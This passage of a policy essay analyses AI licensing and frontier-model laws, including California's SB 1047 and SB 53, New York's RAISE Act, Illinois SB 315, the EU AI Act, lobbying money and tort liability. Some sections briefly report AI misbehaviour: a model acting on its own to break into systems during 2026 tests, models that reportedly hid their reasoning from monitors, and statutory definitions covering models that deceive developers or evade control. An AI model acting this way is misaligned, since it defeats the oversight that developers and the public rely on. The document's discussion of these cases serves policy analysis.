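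A licensing law could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. American courts have required film censors to decide quickly and allow prompt review by a judge. Similar rules for AI would make it harder for a regulator to delay a small developer or punish a critic.

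### Do AI companies want to be licensed?

Altman's request for regulation at a 2023 hearing made some people suspicious. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* called it a smart maneuver, since a company that expects regulation may as well appear to welcome it and help shape it. But the industry did not agree on what to ask for. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM, which wanted rules for particular uses of AI, opposed a new agency and said only that some AI tools should potentially need a license.

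Two years later, Altman's priorities had changed. He told senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). In comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI and Google supported a federal law that would override conflicting state rules, according to Just Security. OpenAI also opposed California's SB 1047, which didn't require a license.

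This record doesn't fit the theory that large AI companies have consistently sought licensing to keep out competitors. If OpenAI had mainly wanted a barrier to entry, it would have had good reason to keep asking for one when Congress failed to act. Its lobbying looks more like an effort to get a few uniform rules that would leave it free to expand. Still, the 2023 request may not have been sincere. Altman had asked for a license that would apply mostly to future systems, so he risked little by asking, and the request may have made OpenAI look responsible.

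Leading companies are asking for outside limits again in 2026. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe deployments, and OpenAI has proposed common limits on AI capability. A common limit could become a barrier to entry if the current leaders wrote it to suit themselves. A better test of their motives than these proposals would be whether they support a bill that covers their existing models, lets outsiders judge the results and gives newcomers a clear way to qualify.

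### The cost of training and the conditions of a license

Supporters of licensing reply that training costs already keep most companies out. GeekWire reported that Altman told the Senate in 2023 that oversight should focus on the small number of companies able to train the most advanced models. By a rough calculation, a training run of 10^26 operations would take an H100 chip about 69 million hours at 40% of its top speed. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million before salaries, data and failed experiments, so a $5 million license would add less than 4%.

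This reply is weaker if training gets cheaper and the license depends on what a model can do, as Altman preferred. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year while chip prices stayed the same, the $140 million run would cost about $5.2 million after three years, and the license would nearly double the total cost. A threshold based on computing power would exempt the cheaper run, but an equally capable model would then go unreviewed.

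Licenses can also carry conditions that large companies would rather avoid. Under Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, developers would have to disclose essential information about their models' training data and limits, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate the models. A public database would record serious incidents. A separate part of the framework would let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Some of these duties would help new competitors, who could learn from the leaders' accidents and compare their own models with the researchers' results.

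The regulator would need its own technical staff to enforce such conditions. If it had to rely on applicants' own tests, the largest companies would have an advantage because they have the most people to prepare a convincing application.

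## What did the fight over California's SB 1047 show?

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on companies training the largest AI models without requiring them to get a license. California's legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. One sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the group behind the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so the bill shows what some people worried about losing control of AI asked a government to do. Companies, investors and members of Congress wrote letters explaining why they supported or opposed it.

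### What the bill required

The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning, or further training an existing model. In June 2024 the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed for coverage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

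The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if its actions would be a crime when done by a person. This provision would have covered catastrophic misalignment without requiring anyone to prove what the model's goals were.

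Under SB 1047, a company planning to train a covered model would first have had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The bill required the protocol to describe the company's tests, how those tests allowed for later changes to the model, when the company would shut the model down, and how it could revise the protocol. The company would also have had to publish a copy, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

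Before release, the company had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check each year whether the company complied with these rules, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement for the attorney general.

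Companies also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if doing so demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The PyPI incident of 2026 would have been hard to judge. The damage was far below $500 million, and the ban on risky uses did not extend to reasonable testing. But the model had acted on its own, so Anthropic would have had to decide whether the episode raised the risk of a critical harm.

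Employees could take concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, and the company could not stop them or retaliate. They needed reasonable cause to believe that the company was violating its safety duties or that, even if it had broken no law, a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The bill would have let the attorney general sue for damages or ask a court to order a company to change its conduct. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a $140 million training run, the maximum fines would have been $14 million and $42 million. Both are much smaller than the losses from a $500 million disaster, so the threat of damages would probably have mattered more to a large company.

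### The August amendments

Legislators changed the bill substantially in August. The California Legislature's text of July 3 differed from the version that passed in these ways:

| | July 3 text | Text that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" that its models posed no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | An existing agency, with a nine-member board to approve its rules |
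| Annual compliance document | Signed under penalty of perjury | A statement with no perjury clause |
| Fines | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Orders to shut down or delete a model | Named as a remedy | Not named, though courts could issue other orders |
| Safety protocol | Filed with the new division | Published with redactions |
| Independent audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
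| Ban at unreasonable risk | Commercial or public use and release | Also most internal use |
| Prices for access to models | Developers had to publish a uniform price list | No requirement |

The amendments mostly moved enforcement from before a disaster to after it. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Action Fund, Calvin explained that the new standard, "reasonable care", was the most common one in existing law on accidental harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* said the change would probably make safety work less rigorous and the law more predictable.

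Some changes, however, made the bill stricter. Audits would begin two years earlier, and the public would see the protocols. The ban on risky use, which had applied only to commercial or public use, now also covered a company's own use of a model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company that thought a model too dangerous to sell therefore could not have put it to work internally instead.

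Anthropic had asked for much of this in a July 23 letter, in which it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it (Anthropic, 2024). It wanted the state to make companies publish protocols and tell the truth about them, without dictating their contents. Under its proposal, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor protocol had contributed to it. Legislators dropped the new division, the perjury clause and the pricing rule, all of which Anthropic had opposed. They kept the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and a requirement for cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

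### Supporters and opponents

The Action Fund's fellow sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality and corporate power. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. After the veto, Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) described the bill as a way to hold big technology companies accountable. The coalition thus included people concerned mainly with corporate power, who could support the same text as people worried about extinction.

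The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. At least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter to Newsom in September supporting it, according to the bill's Wikipedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, said California should probably pass the bill.

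Anthropic came close to endorsing the amended bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. Anthropic (2024) also worried in the letter that unclear rules for auditors could distract them from safety, and that the attorney general could still ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred.

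OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter sent the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that dangers such as biological weapons were national security matters for the federal government, and that different state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI hadn't criticized a single provision. Kwon did mention the safety protocols and the new board, but he objected to a state enforcing such rules and didn't explain what was wrong with the rules.

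Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters expressing concerns, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavorable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator campaigned against the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), written for a coalition of business groups after the bill was amended, said that no amount of clarification could fix the bill. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who also invests in AI companies, told Fortune (2024) that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but this one was not.

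Several of California's members of Congress opposed the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published an August 7 letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat. OpenAI quoted her warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. Eight members wrote to Newsom the week after her letter. In an August 19 letter, the House Science Committee Democrats welcomed the amendments but still saw substantial problems in the bill's basic design. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's supporters, said the members had wrongly claimed that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not exist. The bill only required developers to consider such guidance.

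### Would developers have gone to jail?

Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury means knowingly lying under oath. An honest but mistaken prediction about a model would not have been perjury.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a more careful version of the objection. Executives would have had to swear to estimates of how severe a future harm might be and how likely their protocol was to fail. The firm argued that executives would fear prosecution for leaving something out, so lawyers would make them list every imaginable risk and the documents would become less informative. That is a reasonable criticism of the July text, but it has little to do with jailing people for honest mistakes. The August amendments removed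 the perjury clause.

Wiener's letter was also inaccurate about enforcement. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The bill at the time allowed fines for violations that had harmed nobody, which was one of Anthropic's main complaints. Legislators amended it in August to limit fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

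### Would the bill have covered startups?

Wiener said startups were exempt because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that some startups had raised more than that to pay for training. Some had, but a startup with $100 million for a single training run is hardly a small business.

The firm had a better point about fine-tuning. The July text covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. At about $140 million for 10^26 operations, that much fine-tuning would cost about $42 million. Few startups could have afforded it then, but the price would fall as chips improved. The August text added a permanent minimum cost of $10 million, adjusted for inflation.

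The firm misread the bill in other parts of its argument. It claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the main duties fell on a "developer", and a company became a developer only by training or fine-tuning above the thresholds. The firm also counted three existing models as exceeding the fine-tuning threshold, but it used figures for training those models from scratch, and no publicly released model was yet large enough to be covered.

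SB 1047 could still have affected startups indirectly. If a court had ordered a developer to switch off its model, companies that had built products on it would have lost access. They would also have been worse off if developers had stopped publishing models for others to adapt.

### Would it have banned open models?

Opponents said the bill required a "kill switch" that developers of open-weight models could not provide for downloaded copies. Andreessen Horowitz noted that the July text required the ability to shut down "a covered model" and did not limit this to models the developer controlled. But the same text classed an unmodified copy as a "derivative" of the model, and developers had to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled. Wiener's reading, that downloaded copies were exempt, was therefore more natural. The August text removed the ambiguity by limiting the duty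 to models the developer controlled.

The more serious objection concerned what people might do with a model after downloading it. The bill required developers to test for the effects of later changes, including the removal of safeguards. The Assembly committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety after someone else had extensively fine-tuned it. It cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. It also cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

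Later amendments reduced this burden. The amended bill required developers to take reasonable care rather than guarantee safety, and did not hold them responsible for harm to which their models had made no material contribution. In a letter published by the R Street Institute, a coalition conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted that it would phase out open models near the frontier. This could have happened if open models became capable of mass harm and nobody found safeguards that survived fine-tuning. Supporters of the bill could reply that a developer should not publish such a model. The dispute was therefore partly about how dangerous future models would be.

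### The votes and the veto

The Senate approved an early version in the spring by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to Tech Policy Press. The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for rejecting the bill on September 29. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

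His first objection identifies a real weakness of compute thresholds, but that weakness is a reason to cover more models rather than none. His second objection is weaker when the risk is misalignment. When a company trains a general-purpose model, it often doesn't know how customers will use it, and the break-ins of 2026 happened before the models involved had any customers.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought an evidence-based state law might be justified if Congress failed to act. He then convened a group of experts on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). In 2025, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener.

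### What the bill means for the critique

The fight over SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear of misaligned AI leads people to rely on companies. The Assembly committee's analysis opened with a letter from current and former AI company employees who feared losing control of AI systems. They wrote that companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that the companies' own governance structures would not be enough to change this. The committee concluded that the bill was the bare minimum Californians should expect.

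Anthropic's July letter even based an argument for liability on what a model can be trained to do. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, Anthropic wrote, no court would blame the manufacturer, which could not have prevented it. But developers can in principle train an AI system to refuse to take part in destruction, so they should have a duty to investigate the danger and take reasonable precautions. Anthropic thus located safety in the model and concluded that its maker should be legally responsible, whereas the critics expect people who locate safety there to leave the problem to the maker.

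Newsom's second objection resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a property of the model, but he used it to veto binding limits on frontier developers. Andreessen Horowitz likewise wanted the law to punish bad conduct instead of regulating the technology. Still, looking beyond the model doesn't always weaken regulation, since Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before the veto.

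The bill's contents support the critics more than its politics do. Each company would have designed and run its own tests and made the first judgment about whether a risk was unreasonable. The state could have issued binding rules for auditors but only guidance for developers. Wiener presented the main duties as things that large developers had already promised to do. SB 1047 would still have been an external constraint, because it would have made this in-house technical work a legal obligation. A company that refused to write a protocol or admit an auditor would have broken the law.

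Courts would have made the final decision on whether a developer had taken reasonable care, but the companies would have influenced the standard. A judge could consider whether the developer's protocol was better or worse than those of developers with comparable models. One careful company could therefore have made its rivals look negligent, but the comparison would not have exposed a weak protocol if every company had one.

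Even so, a legal duty would have been harder to abandon than a promise. Wiener warned in July 2024 that companies might change their voluntary commitments under competitive pressure, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of such pressure. Under SB 1047 a company could have rewritten its protocol and published the new version within 30 days, but the bill would still have banned it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if its rivals were careless.

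The drafters' reasons for leaving so much to the companies are less clear. They may have seen safety as a technical matter for developers, as the critique suggests. But Anthropic argued for leaving it to companies because safety research was too new for the state to know which practices worked, and a modest bill also had a better chance of passing. Most of the August changes that limited the state's powers were responses to industry complaints, which suggests that lobbying and political caution mattered whatever the drafters thought about misalignment.

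One bill isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and California is an unusual place to test them. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies there, so opponents' threats of job losses could carry more weight there than elsewhere. The letters also record the arguments people were willing to make in public, which may not have been their reasons for taking a side. A LessWrong commentary, *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, proposed asking OpenAI whether it would support the same bill as a federal law. If OpenAI said no, its objection to state regulation could not have been its only reason for opposing the bill.

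## What do the laws passed since SB 1047 require of developers?

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described the vetoed bill as a stricter version of SB 53. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 and legislators largely rewrote soon afterwards. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

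All four laws rely heavily on plans that developers write for themselves. They differ in whether a developer only has to publish its plan or must also follow it, let an auditor check that it did, or obey an official who forbids a release.

### Coverage, deadlines and penalties

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | General-purpose models, with extra duties normally starting above 10^25 operations |
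| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarize risks at release, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a framework, summarize risks, register | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and annual audits | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure models, keep records for regulators |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
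| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general and the emergency management agency | European Commission |
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

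The state laws share most of their wording, including a definition of catastrophic risk that covers misalignment. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

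The duty to report incidents to California is narrow. Developers must report deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and any harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk materializes. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-ins during Anthropic's 2026 tests were the best-documented misalignment of the year, but Anthropic may have had no duty to report them because they probably met none of these conditions. They caused no known injuries, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, not deception.

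The unreleased models that reportedly hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them are a stronger candidate for reporting. But the developer would first decide whether the behavior had raised the risk of a catastrophe, and any report it filed would be exempt from public records requests.

### Who sets the standard and who checks?

| Duty | Who sets the standard | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
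| Publish a plan | The state lists the topics; the developer decides what to promise | Any reader; the attorney general can sue if the plan is missing or incomplete |
| Follow the plan | The developer | The developer and the attorney general, joined in Illinois by an auditor |
| Report incidents | The legislature | The developer first, then the state agency |
| Undergo an audit (Illinois) | The legislature, using the developer's own framework | An auditor the developer hires |
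| Hold back a dangerous model | In the states, only the developer; in the EU, the developer and the Commission | The same parties |

SB 53 lists ten topics that the framework must cover. They include how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The law doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous or which safeguards are good enough.

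Under SB 53, a developer that violates its own framework breaks the law, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. About eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law does not prohibit such a change. The law may even encourage vague promises, because a company that commits to little is less likely to violate its framework. SB 53 does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

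The fines are small for the companies involved. At its reported revenue for the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 20 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for a company earning at that rate all year would be about $800 million. A lawsuit by an attorney general could still drive away customers or embarrass a company before investors, but only if someone learns of the violation.

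New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate without filing a disclosure statement, a requirement that resembles licensing. The statement mostly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law lets officials reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

### Illinois's annual audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of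 its published documents, though it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises.

The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied with its duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The auditor checks whether a company complied with the law and its own framework, but has no duty to decide whether the framework is adequate or the model is safe. Suppose a framework promises sabotage tests before employees start using a new model, and the auditor finds that they used one for a month before anyone tested it. The auditor would have to describe the lapse and the company's explanation, and the attorney general could seek a fine. If the framework had promised those tests only before public release, the same conduct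 would have complied with it.

Anthropic already commissions a yearly review with a similar focus on procedure. The Illinois law adds a legal right of access for auditors. METR had inside access to Anthropic because the company agreed to it, whereas a developer that withholds necessary documents from an Illinois auditor will violate the statute. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification, which is fair as far as procedures are concerned.

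The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the report. If the developer removes the most important evidence as a trade secret, officials may have trouble judging whether the auditor was too lenient.

### The release ban that New York dropped

The first version of the RAISE Act went further than any of the current state laws. It prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that this version also required annual safety reviews and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

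Legislators passed that version in June 2025. The technology industry then lobbied against it, and Hochul proposed changes to scale it back, according to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her explanation that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

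Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, reached a compromise. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original and adopts most of California's wording. It drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of what they were. Bores kept the 72-hour deadline, and the new state office can write further rules on what developers must report or publish.

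Only the EU still gives officials power over a model's release. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet the Act's requirements. Developers that sign it write their own frameworks and decide which risks are acceptable, much as they do in California. But they also promise not to proceed when they find a risk unacceptable, and they must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

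### Enforcement and the federal challenge

These laws have little enforcement history to judge them by. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, and the Commission gained its power to fine these developers only in August 2026. California's attorney general has been able to sue since January, but the state's first anonymized summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027.

The federal government may displace the state laws before they have much effect. IAPP reported that the White House issued an executive order in late 2025 that relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding to counter state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then. It argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC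 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress could override these state laws by statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would also require twice-yearly audits of frontier developers, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill.

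That draft shows that preemption need not weaken developers' duties, since Illinois will require an audit only once a year. But the states would lose the power to add stricter rules, and so far they have moved faster than Congress. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national framework.

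### Campaign money on both sides

The best-funded opponent of strict state rules is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, shows it began the year with $39.3 million. By the end of March it had received $25 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, given $10 million to other political committees and still had $51.1 million.

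That filing covers only one committee. NOTUS reported that the network said it and its affiliated super PACs and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, and that its main donors that year included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported that Meta separately put $45 million into a super PAC to fight state AI bills.

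On the other side is Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs. It opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). By the end of June it said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that and announced another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). The company says neither donation may be used to influence elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. As a nonprofit, Public First Action can keep its donors private, so official filings don't show how much of its money comes from people worried about AI safety.

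The two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, according to election filings tallied in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). More than 40% of that, $21.3 million, was spent supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future opposed him, and he lost in June. A legislator considering a similar bill could reasonably take his loss as a warning, though it doesn't show that the money decided the race. Bores's defeat did not deter Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, who signed SB 315 on July 6.

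### External control or self-governance made law?

These laws can be read as early steps toward outside control. New York added a shorter deadline and an office that can write rules to California's model, and Illinois added an auditor. If legislators later want to set minimum safeguards, they will already have a list of developers, incoming reports and officials who know how to read them.

These laws can also be read as making existing company practices mandatory. SB 53's findings describe safety frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had adopted voluntarily. The law also resembles what Anthropic asked for during the debate over SB 1047, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. But it leaves out the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had offered to accept.

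The refusal test helps decide between these readings. A developer breaks the law if it refuses to publish a framework, follow it or admit the auditor Illinois requires, so these are real external constraints. But releasing a dangerous model does not in itself break any of the three state laws, unless the developer promised in its own framework not to. On the decision that matters most, whether to release such a model, the second reading is more accurate in the United States and the first fits the EU better.

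Industry pressure explains this gap better than the misalignment framing does. The RAISE Act is the clearest case. Between its two versions, companies lobbied and the governor threatened a veto. The final version dropped the release ban and reduced the fines, though the sponsor and the dangers it named stayed much the same. It still lists evasion of human control as a catastrophic risk, so legislators weakened the remedy while still treating misalignment as a concern. That concern has also helped motivate funding for the campaign for regulation. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first donation to Public First Action, one reason it gave was that powerful AI systems can act against their users' intentions and outside their control.

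Opposition is only part of the explanation, because the industry was divided. Anthropic supported SB 53, while several trade groups opposed it or asked for amendments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, joined Anthropic in supporting the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported. Companies may have come to accept outside checks, or they may have supported a bill that left the hardest decisions to them.

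The framing could still help explain why even the stricter bills had developers write their own safety plans. Legislators who thought of the danger as a fault inside a model might turn to the people who built it. But a state with few AI specialists would have had reason to do the same however it described the danger.

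## Could liability and mandatory insurance change what developers do?

State fines for frontier developers are capped at $1 million to $3 million per violation, but a company that loses a lawsuit may have to pay for all the harm it caused. Critics say the misalignment framing draws attention away from remedies such as liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's SB 53, unlike the vetoed SB 1047, doesn't focus on making companies liable for harm from their AI systems. Victims therefore have to rely mostly on tort law, the general law of compensation for injuries, which judges developed long before AI existed.

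### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

A victim who sues for negligence must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Product liability requires proof that a product was defective, for example because its design was unsafe or it came without a warning. Strict liability, which traditionally covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants strict liability for advanced AI, compares frontier AI development to these activities.

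Any of these doctrines might fail a victim of the PyPI incident. If the security company whose database the model entered had sued Anthropic for negligence, it could have argued that a careful developer would have checked whether the test machines were online. But Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, so the company might recover nothing if its only loss was the cost of a cleanup. Product liability probably wouldn't help either, because it generally covers products that a company has sold or distributed, and Anthropic was testing the model internally. Under strict liability, the security company wouldn't have to prove that Anthropic was careless, but a court would first have to decide that testing such a model was abnormally dangerous.

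To count as abnormally dangerous, an activity must be uncommon and pose a highly significant risk even when everyone is careful. Weil thinks training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes enormous computing resources, so the dispute will be about the risk. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make the activity harder to call uncommon.

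Ramakrishnan would rather improve negligence law. He wants courts to require developers to take care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. A victim who proved such a malfunction could reach a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. The more clearly a model misbehaved, the easier it would be to sue its developer.

### Chatbot cases and new bills

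California's AB 316 already bars defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because an AI system acted autonomously, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case. Jurors may still reason as some of Nguyen and colleagues' participants did. When those participants learned that an AI system could not bear fault, they moved some of its share of the fault to the victim or the user. Another California law lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

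Most of the early lawsuits that Ramakrishnan lists concern chatbots and vulnerable users. In 2025, a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and treated the chatbot as a product. No state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so these cases are unlikely to produce a ruling that other courts must follow.

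In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the estate of a teenager who died by suicide alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google model. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer defended itself by claiming that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behavior. The dispute is over what the company did, so a lawsuit about a model's conduct can expose the management decisions that critics say the misalignment framing hides.

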